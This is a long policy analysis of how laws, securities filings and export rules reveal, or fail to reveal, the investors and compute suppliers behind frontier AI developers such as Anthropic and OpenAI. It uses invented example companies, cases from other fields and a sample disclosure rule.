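| Meaning of "interest" | Anthropic if private (5% or more) | Anthropic as a listed company (50% or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's value | Amazon and Google | Nobody |
| Share of the votes | Founder LLC | Founder LLC |

Anthropic listed six weeks before the law takes effect, so the right-hand column applies. Its partners will not appear under either reading, and Founder LLC exceeds the threshold by only 0.1 percentage points. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may not appear either, because its special share has no financial value and does not carry a majority of the general vote. The trust uses that share to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

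If Anthropic were private, it would also have had to name past owners. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, owned almost 8% of the company until it began selling its stake in 2024, well within the five-year period. The statute oddly refers to people who formerly held an interest in "such owner or its predecessors", which could mean former owners of the developer or of its shareholders. Wiley takes it to mean former owners of the developer, which makes much more sense.

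The wording on current owners fits a test based on share of value slightly better than one based on votes. The legislature wrote "interest" rather than "voting securities", the term in the federal rules. The federal definition of a beneficial owner also includes someone who has only the power to sell a security, and Amazon has that power over its Anthropic shares. But a 50% threshold looks like a test of control, which suggests votes. The regulator could settle this in its filing instructions.

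OpenAI is still private, so the 5% threshold applies to it. If an interest means a share of value, Microsoft, which held 24% in September 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation should both appear. It is less clear whether Amazon would, because it agreed to invest "up to" $50 billion and OpenAI has not published the resulting percentage. A supplier with less than 5% would not appear, however much compute it sold.

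OpenAI may go public as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It would then have to update its statement, which might no longer name Microsoft. Google and Meta have been listed for years, and SpaceXAI's parent, SpaceX, went public in June, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI is therefore the only one of the five main American developers to which the stricter threshold clearly applies, though perhaps only for a few months.

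A partner that owns 49% of a listed developer through non-voting shares could be missing from both the New York statement and the federal reports. A higher threshold for listed companies would be reasonable if federal filings already named such large shareholders.

It is also unclear who will be able to read the owner lists. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. This could mean publishing only company names, but the exception for contact details would be unnecessary if nothing else in the statements could be published, so the requirement may cover more than names. Journalists could also request the statements under New York's freedom-of-information law. Section 1428 does not specifically exempt the statements from such requests, but companies could argue that parts of them are trade secrets.

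New York may be able to obtain more information without a new law. Under Section 1428, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and Wiley notes that the office can add reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could try to use these powers to require developers to name their main compute suppliers. A developer might reply that the legislature listed the information it wanted and did not include suppliers.

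### Safety laws in New York, California, Illinois and the EU

The rest of the RAISE Act concerns the models themselves. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and any frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, which might involve describing a cloud provider's role.

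The definition of "deploy" could also cover a partner's early access to a model. It includes making a model available to a third party to use or combine with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Larch gave Northcloud a model to put into a search engine, Larch would have to publish its report by the time it did so. If Northcloud called the first month a test, as Microsoft might have done with GPT-4 in India, the two companies could argue that Larch had not yet deployed the model.

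Incident reporting rules have a similar gap. Under the New York definitions, a theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If thieves copied Larch's weights from Northcloud's data centre and nobody was hurt, Larch would not have to report it under that part of the definition.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as New York's law and defines affiliates the same way. But it has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer can comply without naming an investor or cloud provider. California law protects employees who report dangers, so they may sometimes reveal what a partner asked for.

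Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes it as similar to California's law, but with independent audits of safety compliance. The Paypers' summary doesn't mention any requirement to list owners or suppliers. An auditor might still need to find out who can copy a model's weights, and a partnership contract may contain that information.

The EU AI Act places its duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act does not define "affiliate". Providers must keep technical documents that include the compute and energy used in training, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks if a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

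A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps companies comply with the EU AI Act. It includes a standard form on which developers record a model's training compute and distribution channels. The European Commission could learn from an entry for a cloud marketplace that a partner resells the model. But neither the Act nor the code requires developers to list their investors, publish their cloud contracts or report which partners can delay a release.

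### Merger filings and the export rule

Premerger notification can give US authorities a detailed view of a partnership, but the law keeps the filings confidential unless the government needs them in a case. The buyer and the target both file information with the FTC and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing the deal. Purchases of non-voting shares generally require no filing, so the authorities may not receive one for an AI partnership.

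A new export rule collects a different kind of information, about who uses the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, put it into effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they apparently could rent them in data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

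BIS measures this in *total processing performance*, a score based on a chip's top speed and the precision of its calculations. The limit is 12 million points, and an Nvidia H100 scores 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips frontier developers use. It is also less than half what an earlier rule would have let each customer import in a year without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

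A chip seller has to learn about its customer's customers to show that it didn't know of a prohibited use. Suppose Northcloud orders chips for a data centre in Norway. The seller must get information about Northcloud's checks on the companies that rent from it, including whether anyone in China or another restricted country owns or controls them. If Northcloud refuses, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects sellers to keep records of these checks.

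The duty continues after delivery. The seller must warn the data centre that renting above the limit to restricted companies later on will require permission, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The rule can also apply when a permitted customer uses the servers to train or supply models for a restricted company, so a data centre may have to ask a developer who its customers are as well as who owns it. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

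Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require a licence regardless of how the chips will be used, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. To use that exception, the supplier must send BIS monthly reports on the companies involved, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the type and number of chips. If Northcloud bought chips for Larch to use in Malaysia, the government would learn of the purchase from these reports. The reports might also name Larch, depending on whether a company that rents the chips remotely counts as an end user.

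These checks could give suppliers useful information about their competitors. For example, Oracle plans to offer Google's TPUs. If Google shipped them to an Oracle data centre abroad, Google might have to ask about Oracle's customers, some of which could be Google's rivals. The rule does not require anyone to publish the information.

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, such as Amazon's Indiana campus, because their chips haven't been exported. Most of what is known about frontier developers' compute concerns these data centres. Parts of the rule also may not last. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS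 clearer powers, but Congress has not passed it. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Federal reporting plans that lapsed

The US government had planned to collect much more information about compute. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the most powerful models and from owners of large computing clusters. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed rules for those reports. They would have covered clusters able to carry out 10²⁰ calculations a second, roughly the power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the proposed rules never took effect.

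Reports on clusters would have helped the government see which companies had enough compute to train a frontier model. They would have been less useful for understanding partnerships, because knowing who owned a cluster does not show who rented it, at what price, or whether the owner could take it back.

Another plan, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have let approved companies build data centres around the world without a separate export licence for each one. In return, they would have had to report to BIS and keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it with the new export rule in November 2026. The replacement collects information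 about compute for a narrower purpose, mainly to find Chinese users.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

Where no law applies, developers choose what to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, gives companies up to 100 points for the information they release about their main models. It covers training data, compute, risks, use and effects on society. The first edition, in 2023, included a question about who owned the hardware used to build each model.

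Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that thirteen companies scored 40 points on average in the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Among the six companies assessed every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last.

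Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the addition of four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The weakness on compute is better established, because the researchers found the whole industry opaque about it. Ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also published none of the main environmental information, such as energy use. Outsiders can use electricity figures to estimate how much compute a developer has, so without them claims about capacity are harder to check.

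The index measures openness about models more than about business relationships. A developer could name its cloud provider without disclosing what it owes that provider or what happens if the developer leaves. IBM, which received the best score, has its own cloud business and was not one of the developers in the FTC's partnership study. The researchers concluded that transparency depended mainly on each company's priorities, and OpenAI's and Meta's falling scores show that those priorities can change quickly.

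### What each source reveals about Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon and Anthropic are now both listed companies, so outsiders can learn more about their partnership than about most others. Nearly all of it comes from securities filings:

| Source | Amazon's stake | The compute contract | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prospectus | 14.6% after the offering, plus convertible notes | The minimum of $110 billion, the end date and how Anthropic can leave, but not the contract itself | Anyone |
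| Amazon's reports to shareholders | Gains and losses on the investment | A general reference, with payments included in larger totals | Anyone |
| Reports by 5% shareholders | Nothing, because the shares have no votes | Nothing | Anyone |
| New York, section 1428 | Nothing, because Anthropic is listed and Amazon owns less than 50% | Nothing | State officials, and possibly the public |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing, unless Anthropic's safety framework mentions Amazon's role | Anyone |
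| EU AI Act | Nothing | How much compute Anthropic used to train a model, but not the terms on which it bought it | The Commission |
| US premerger filings | Normally nothing, because the shares have no votes | Normally nothing | The FTC and the Justice Department |
| US export rule | Nothing | Possibly the number and type of chips sent to Amazon's data centres in five countries | The Commerce Department |

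## The case for mandatory disclosure and the objections to it

Anthropic published many of its partnership terms because it wanted to sell shares to the public. A law could require similar disclosure from every frontier developer and its partners, whether or not they sell shares. The argument for such a law has four premises:

1. Partners can affect outcomes the public cares about, such as competition, financial stability and safety.
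2. Outsiders lack the facts to judge whether partners are doing so.
3. People who received the facts could act on them, and would.
4. The benefits of their actions would exceed the costs of disclosure.

Microsoft's power over OpenAI's compute and its early test of GPT-4 in India are good evidence that partners can matter, but they don't show that partners usually do.

Outsiders still lack many of the facts, but fewer than before. Two competition lawyers, Weber and Levesque (2025), note in *Cloud and Competition Policy* that the FTC's compulsory study revealed details that had not been public. Lee (April 2026) complained in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* that Microsoft did not separate its cloud revenue by its relationship with the customer, so outsiders could only estimate how much came from OpenAI. Microsoft has since published its total income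 from OpenAI, but not how much of it was for cloud services.

Companies can also stop publishing a useful figure. Nvidia reported more than $23 billion of sales billed to Singapore in its financial year ending January 2025. In May 2025 federal investigators looking into suspected chip smuggling to China asked for records of Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Nvidia then stopped listing Singapore separately, according to a letter from Senators Warren and Wyden described in Anews' *US senators press Nvidia CEO over Singapore sales reporting, China chip diversion* (2026). The senators suspect that Nvidia wanted to hide the extent of its ties to Megaspeed, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

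### What supporters have asked for

Supporters of disclosure want different facts disclosed to different readers. In April 2025, Senators Warren and Wyden wrote to Google and Microsoft, worried that the companies' AI partnerships "circumvent our antitrust laws" (Senator Warren's office, *Warren, Wyden Launch Investigation into Google, Microsoft Partnerships with AI Developers*, 2025). The senators asked how much the developers had paid the cloud providers, whether Google and Microsoft had exclusive licences, and whether the two companies planned to buy their partners, according to DCD's *US senators demand information from Microsoft and Google about AI deals*. In December 2026, the senators asked Nvidia for its customer lists and the final destinations of its chips. The companies would send these answers to the senators rather than publish them.

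In June 2026 Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act, with support from the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform. AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) explains that the Treasury's Office of Financial Research would collect data from banks, insurers and funds on their loans to, and shares in, companies that support AI infrastructure. The office would then report to Congress.

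Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a broader bill, the AUDIT AI Act, on November 19. It would give the SEC 180 days to write disclosure rules, according to Faisal's *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals* (2026). IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026) explains that public companies outside the financial sector would have to identify the joint ventures, leases and guarantees behind their AI infrastructure. The SEC could also require them to disclose ownership stakes, major counterparties and contractual commitments. The bill would reveal arrangements like Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's equipment, but it seems to leave out OpenAI itself as long as the company stays private. Both this bill and the AI Bubble Transparency Act will lapse if the current Congress ends without passing them.

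The SEC already enforces disclosure rules for listed companies. In October 2026 its enforcement director, David Woodcock, warned that the agency would act if their AI disclosures were inadequate. *SEC Again Puts Disclosures In Focus* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, advised companies to check that they explain deals in which they invest in their own customers.

AI safety advocates have mostly asked developers to disclose facts about their models, not their contracts. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that a transparency rule requires companies to disclose what outsiders need "to evaluate whether companies are telling the truth", without dictating what companies do.

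### Who could act on the facts

Competition authorities have the strongest powers, but they don't always act on what they know. Microsoft told the CMA about its 2023 agreement with OpenAI, but the CMA opened its inquiry too late to review the influence Microsoft already had. Still, Microsoft gave up its exclusive supply right during the inquiry. A regulator therefore needs both the facts early and the legal power to act on them.

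Hendrix and Jackson (2026) write in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Congress will be better placed to get answers from January 3, 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses and gain subpoena power. A committee could then demand a partnership contract without any new law. But it has to know what to ask for, and it could easily miss a side letter that nobody outside the companies has heard of.

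Disclosure lets investors sell their shares or demand a higher return, and it lets customers make backup plans. If a hospital learned that Northcloud, the invented cloud provider, could take back Larch's servers at 90 days' notice, the hospital could test a second developer's model before it needed one.

Disclosure lets researchers find patterns that no single reader would notice. Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry*, matched US records of drug companies' payments to doctors with the prescriptions of 725,169 doctors and other prescribers. About 47% had received payments, and those payments were associated with higher prescribing costs. This doesn't show that the payments caused the higher costs, but nobody could have looked for the connection on this scale without the published records. Researchers studying AI partnerships would have only a handful of frontier developers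 to compare, so they would have to rely on case studies.

### Payments to doctors

Perlis and Perlis used records that exist because of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act. Since August 2013, the Act has required drug and device companies to report what they give doctors, from research money to lunches, and the government publishes the reports in a searchable database.

*Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) uses four large drug companies' payments from 2012 to 2019 to compare Massachusetts and Minnesota, where the Act changed little because they already had disclosure laws, with neighbouring states that had none. Relative to Minnesota, an average neighbouring state had about 885 fewer doctors a year accepting meals, and spending on meals fell by about $47,000. Massachusetts's neighbours had a similar drop in the number of doctors, but the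 fall in spending was not statistically significant. Travel payments did not change significantly in either comparison.

Differences in detail might explain why some disclosure laws work better than others. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), in *From symbolism to substance*, credit Massachusetts's state law with a 44% cut in travel payments, but find no significant effect from the laws of Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia. Massachusetts published each payment with the recipient's name and could fine companies up to $5,000 per violation. Maine published only totals, in PDF files. In Minnesota, people had to request the data by email.

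This is weaker evidence for detailed publication than it looks. The 44% is how much travel payments fell in Maryland, which had no law of its own, relative to Massachusetts after the federal law came in. The researchers inferred that Massachusetts's law had already had the same effect. The equivalent estimates for Maine and Minnesota are slightly higher, at 46% and 51%, but are too uncertain to rule out chance. The researchers' earlier study, which compared Massachusetts with its neighbours, found no effect on travel payments. Massachusetts also restricted gifts and required companies to audit themselves, which may have mattered as much as publication.

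Prescribing seems to have changed even less than the payments. In 2021 the government extended the Sunshine Act to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.25 million clinicians and found that the newly covered group's share of cheaper generic drugs rose by 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors', or about two more generic prescriptions in every thousand. The researchers thought this was probably too small to matter clinically.

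A drug company can easily stop buying lunches, and an AI partner might give up an embarrassing right it seldom uses, such as an observer seat, once the public knows about it. But Larch can't easily give up Northcloud's servers, even if the published contract looks bad. The evidence from medicine therefore gives only modest reason to hope that disclosure would change the partners' behaviour, and it is little help in judging whether better-informed investors or regulators would make better decisions.

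### Conflict minerals

In 2010 Congress tried to use disclosure against a much harder problem, the funding of armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The groups were making money from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which manufacturers use in phones, cars and jewellery. Congress hoped that disclosure would cut this income and put pressure on the groups to stop fighting. An SEC rule that followed requires companies whose products need these minerals to ask where the minerals came from and, in some cases, to investigate the supply chain. Companies have filed annual reports under the rule since 2014.

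GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a study by Congress's auditors, found no sign that the SEC's conflict minerals disclosure rule had reduced violence. The study compared the territories that the rule probably affected most with less affected ones, using data from 2004 to 2022. Violence had spread around small gold mines. Gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other minerals, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the rule doesn't cover. The SEC disagreed with some of the findings, and the auditors made adjustments that did not materially change them.

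In 2023, an estimated 62% of the companies that investigated their supply chains for these reports couldn't work out where their minerals came from. Still, companies got better at tracing minerals, and armed groups had fewer chances to profit from tin, tantalum and tungsten.

AI companies wouldn't have the same tracing problem, because they signed the contracts they would have to report. The shift to gold is a more worrying precedent, because if a disclosure rule covered only shareholdings, a partner could gain influence through loans or supply terms instead, and outsiders might end up knowing less than before.

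An appeals court held that the rule violated companies' freedom of speech by making them report that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". Requiring Larch to list Northcloud's rights would probably be legally safer than requiring it to call itself "not independent".

### Danish concrete

Disclosure can also make a market worse. In the early 1990s, Danish concrete companies published similar list prices but gave many customers large secret discounts. In October 1993 the country's competition authority decided to publish the prices that 18 plants actually charged, with a delay of about three months after each sale. It hoped that builders would shop around and push prices down.

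Average prices rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) focuses on Aarhus. Suppliers' prices there had differed from the average by up to 30%, but they ended up within about 2% to 4% of it, and the biggest discounts disappeared. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

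Other explanations don't fit well. Construction was recovering, but concrete production was still below its 1991 level, and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Cement, the main raw material, got cheaper. But the researchers couldn't make a proper comparison, because they had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the authority didn't publish them.

Publishing prices can raise them because it removes the reward for undercutting a competitor. Suppose Northcloud and its competitor Eastcloud each have 10 customers and make a profit of $4 million a month from each. Northcloud could offer a secret discount that lowers its profit to $3 million per customer but wins eight of Eastcloud's customers. When Eastcloud finds out, it matches the discount and wins them back.

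| What Northcloud does | Its profit over a year |
|---|---|
| Offers no discount | 12 × 10 × $4 million = $480 million |
| Offers a discount that stays secret for six months | (6 × 18 × $3 million) + (6 × 10 × $3 million) = $504 million |
| Offers a discount that Eastcloud learns about after one month | (1 × 18 × $3 million) + (11 × 10 × $3 million) = $384 million |

Northcloud gains from the discount only if the discount stays secret for more than five months. If it had to be published promptly, Northcloud and Eastcloud would both keep their prices high without communicating.

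Like the concrete market, the compute market has a few large suppliers that compete year after year and give secret discounts. But a developer can't swap Amazon's chips for Google's as easily as a builder can switch concrete plants. Compute contracts are also enormous and rare, so a supplier has more to gain from winning one. American rail freight may be a closer parallel. Albaek and his co-authors cite two studies that found higher freight rates after Congress made railways disclose the terms of individual contracts.

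Leaving out the price may not be enough, because outsiders can sometimes calculate it. SpaceX's prospectus gave a payment of $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic, and Epoch AI estimated the size of the data centre at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the payment covers just that site:

$1.25 billion ÷ 300,000 ≈ $4,170 per H100-equivalent per month

That is about $5.70 an hour. A rule meant to keep prices confidential would have to withhold either the total payment or the amount of capacity from the public.

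### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies object that disclosure would expose their trade secrets and weaken their bargaining position. If Northcloud gives Larch a 40% discount and has to publish it, every other customer will ask for the same, so Northcloud might offer Larch a smaller discount. This is a good reason to keep unit prices and technical plans private, but a much weaker one for hiding who owns a developer or who can stop it from releasing a model. Publication can also help the weaker side in a negotiation. A small developer that knows how much notice developers usually get before losing servers can ask for the same. Exemptions for trade secrets need limits, however. The one in Vermont's law on payments to doctors restricted what the public could see.

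Disclosing details of data centres could help spies or saboteurs. One reader commenting on the Transformer article warns about "leaking sensitive information across labs or to adversarial states". A building's location and size are hard to hide from satellites, but an attacker would learn more from a document identifying which building held an unreleased model's weights and who could enter it. A rule on disclosing partnerships could leave such details out.

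Congress is already considering a bill that would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The government would publish everything in the reports except confidential commercial information. That exception might not cover a site's security weaknesses, which can be dangerous to publish even if they have no commercial value. A rule requiring disclosure of partnerships would therefore need a separate exemption for security.

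Compliance costs are easier to estimate. The US government put the Sunshine Act's cost to industry at $180 million a year (Cheng et al., 2024). Even if AI disclosure cost that much, the yearly expense would roughly equal what Anthropic earned in one day in the third quarter of 2026. The expense would be harder for a small developer to bear, so a rule could exempt companies below a certain size.

Higher prices could cost far more than paperwork. Anthropic's computing commitments for the year to September 2027 come to $70.7 billion. If disclosure weakened competition enough to raise a bill of that size by 1%, the extra cost would be:

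1% × $70.7 billion = $707 million

That is almost four times the yearly cost of the Sunshine Act. Existing contracts fix many of Anthropic's prices, so the full effect would take years to appear. But the comparison suggests that the case for disclosure depends more on whether the forms reveal prices than on how many forms companies fill in.

Nobody has a comparable estimate of the benefits. Better information might prevent a bad investment or a rushed release, but both are rare and hard to count. The fourth premise is therefore the least certain, although it is much easier to defend for facts that companies have on file and competitors can't use.

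### Unread reports and weak substitutes

Most people never look at the information that companies disclose for their benefit. *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy* describes a survey of 1,005 US adults in which 63.5% said knowing about drug companies' gifts was important in choosing a doctor. But *Orthopaedic Trauma Surgeons' Financial Relationships With Industry* cites research showing that in 2016 only 12.9% of patients knew they could look up such payments, and 3.1% knew whether their own doctor had received any.

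Disclosure may affect even people who don't read it. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, a study of 1,388 adults, linked disclosure to lower trust in people's own doctors, whether or not they knew of any payments. A developer with few ties to its suppliers might similarly lose trust when its competitors' contracts become public.

Low readership of disclosures matters less for AI partnerships, because a few hundred analysts, journalists and officials could study them on everyone else's behalf. Rijo and Cape Fear Advisors found important gaps in Anthropic's filing within weeks. Ordinary customers would learn about such gaps from the news. *The Elephant in the Operating Room* argues instead that patients should be able to see payments to surgeons, even though the effect of disclosure on those payments is hard to isolate. Someone who takes that view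 of AI partnerships needs less proof that disclosure changes anything.

Disclosure could also replace stronger action. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied rules about training data and found a gap between what developers disclose and any real change in their practices. They cite the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute's warning about "transparency-washing", in which openness gives the illusion of reform and serves the interests of large technology companies. Earlier research on payments to doctors similarly found that bans on gifts reduced the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did.

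Disclosing that a partner can release a model before the developer has finished testing it doesn't stop the release, but legislators may need that information to write a sensible ban. They might, however, pass a disclosure law, announce that they have dealt with the problem, and never ban the practice. They could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what a worrying report would trigger, such as a merger review or an independent safety check.

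### Public, confidential, delayed or aggregated

A government doesn't have to publish everything it collects. It could keep the reports confidential, publish them after a delay, or publish only totals and averages. Each choice answers some of the objections:

| Objection | Immediate publication | Confidential reports | Delayed publication | Totals and averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Only if companies can withhold them | Yes, unless the regulator leaks | Partly, since long contracts stay sensitive | Yes, if enough companies report |
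| Coordination on prices | Only if prices stay out | Yes | Only if prices are out of date by then | Yes, if enough companies report |
| Security | Only if site details stay out | Mostly, but the files become a target | Poorly, since the buildings remain in use | Yes |
| Compliance cost | No | No | No | No |
| Unread reports | Yes, if experts read them | Only if the regulator has enough staff | Partly, since old news gets less attention | Partly, since summaries are easy to read |
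| Replacing stronger remedies | Partly, since the public can press for action | Partly, since the regulator can act | Poorly, since the deal is already done | Poorly, since nobody can see which deal is the problem |

The choice also determines who can use the information:

| Reader | Immediate publication | Confidential reports | Delayed publication | Totals and averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Useful, but without the most sensitive terms | Most useful | Often too late | Useful for spotting trends |
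| Investors | Most useful | No direct use | Useful for checking past claims | Useful for judging risk across the industry |
| Customers | Useful when choosing a supplier | No direct use | Little use | Little use |
| Researchers | Most useful | Useful only if the regulator grants access | Useful | Useful for trends, but not for case studies |

Delaying publication offers less protection when contracts last for years. In the Northcloud example, a six-month delay would keep the discount worthwhile. But Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs until 2036, so a price in it could still be current if the government published it in 2030.

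Averages have a similar weakness in a market with so few companies. If a regulator announced that two cloud providers gave an average discount of 30%, the one that gave 20% could work out that the other gave 40%. The FTC staff avoided this problem by writing "at least one", but readers can't tell which partnership the staff meant.

Choosing a form of disclosure for each fact makes more sense than choosing one for a whole contract. Larch could publish Northcloud's stake, the notice Northcloud must give before taking back servers, and which of them can stop a release. It could report unit prices and details of the buildings to a regulator in confidence. The minimum commitment is a harder case because investors need it to judge whether Larch can pay its bills, but a competitor that also knew Larch's capacity could use it to estimate unit prices.

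Confidential reports also require the public to trust the regulator's judgement. For example, nobody outside the CMA can check its conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI without the details it blacked out.

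## Which partnerships a disclosure rule should cover

A disclosure rule needs a trigger, a fact about a partnership that requires the companies to report it. Companies can restructure their deals to avoid a trigger that is too narrow, but one that is too broad forces the regulator to search for the important partnerships among reports on office leases and software subscriptions.

### Wording that already exists

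Legislators and regulators have drafted parts of a test for when disclosure is required. New York's RAISE Act uses ownership percentages. The AUDIT AI Act would let the SEC decide which stakes, counterparties and commitments listed companies must disclose.

The orders in the FTC study are more detailed. The FTC asked each company about its influence over its partner's product launches, prices and hiring. The orders also covered any governance rights a company had "or may exercise", which would include a board seat an investor had left empty, and any "agreement or expectation" of exclusivity. Such open questions suit a one-off study of five companies, but they would be hard to follow as a permanent rule because a company could never be sure it had reported every expectation.

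Under a US regulation, the authorities disregard any "device" for avoiding a merger filing and look at "the substance of the transaction". Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) quoted this rule in a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department. They wanted the agencies to review AI deals as mergers and to block or reverse any that broke the law. A disclosure rule could also look at the substance of a partnership, though the senators did not ask for one.

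### Four possible triggers

*A share of ownership* is the easiest trigger to apply, because companies already keep records of their shareholders. If it counts value instead of votes, it catches Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. It misses lenders, guarantors and suppliers that own no shares, and an investor can avoid it by stopping at 4.9%. Even an enormous investment can fall short. Nvidia planned to put $30 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of around $830 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia to Invest $30Bn in OpenAI, Previous $100Bn Partnership Plan Scrapped*:

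$30 billion ÷ $830 billion ≈ 3.6%

A threshold set as *a sum of money* would cover that investment, along with large loans and supply contracts. It would miss rights that cost nothing, such as early access to a model. Companies could also stay under the threshold by splitting one contract into several, or by replacing a payment with a guarantee, which costs nothing unless the customer defaults. The rule also has to define which payments count toward the sum. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price of Nvidia's deal with the chip company Groq at $20 billion. Nvidia's accounts show $13 billion paid at closing and another $4 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). On those figures, the companies would have to report the deal under a $15 billion threshold only if the later payment counted.

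*A share of the developer's compute* measures dependence directly, so it catches a supplier that has invested nothing. It misses investors without servers, and chip designers whose chips reach the developer through a cloud provider. The result also depends on the unit. Suppose Larch rents 10,000 old chips from Northcloud and 10,000 new ones, each four times as powerful, from Eastcloud. Northcloud supplies half of Larch's chips but a much smaller share of its computing power:

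10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 4 × 10,000) = 20%

If the threshold were 25%, Larch would prefer to count computing power. It could also stay below the threshold by renting equally from five suppliers, but this would not be much of a loophole because Larch would depend less on each of them.

A rule based on a list of rights would cover a partner that has little money at stake but can delay a model's release or sit in on board meetings. It would miss informal influence, such as Nadella's advice on OpenAI's directors. It would also miss technical dependence, which, as Mondaq points out, can tie a developer to one supplier without an exclusivity clause.

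Companies could get around a list of rights by renaming the rights. A parity term in the FTC study, for example, could delay a developer's release without giving its partner a formal veto. The list should therefore describe what a partner can do, whatever the contract calls it. It also needs limits. An unqualified "power to cut off supply" would cover even Larch's electricity company, since almost any supplier can cut off a customer that doesn't pay.

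### A sample rule

The following rule combines all four triggers. It is an illustration, not a real proposal, and its thresholds are only examples.

1. *Scope.* A frontier developer must report its partnerships with companies that invest in it, lend to it, guarantee its debts, license its technology, or supply it with chips, compute or training data. The other company must supply any facts that the developer lacks.
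2. *Triggers.* The duty begins when the companies sign a binding agreement and at least one of these is true:
   - Ownership: either company holds, or has a right to acquire, at least 5% of the other's value, with or without votes.
   - Money: investments, payments, loans and guarantees between them could reach $500 million in total.
   - Compute: the partner supplies at least 20% of the developer's computing power, or receives at least 20% of its spending on compute.
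   - Rights: the partner has exclusivity or a right of first refusal, can delay or block a release or another strategic decision, can appoint a director or observer, has access to model weights or unreleased models, or can reduce supply for reasons other than non-payment or illegal use.
3. *Indirect deals.* Linked agreements count as one, including those made through affiliates, financing companies and intermediaries.
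4. *Avoidance.* The regulator may disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid a report.
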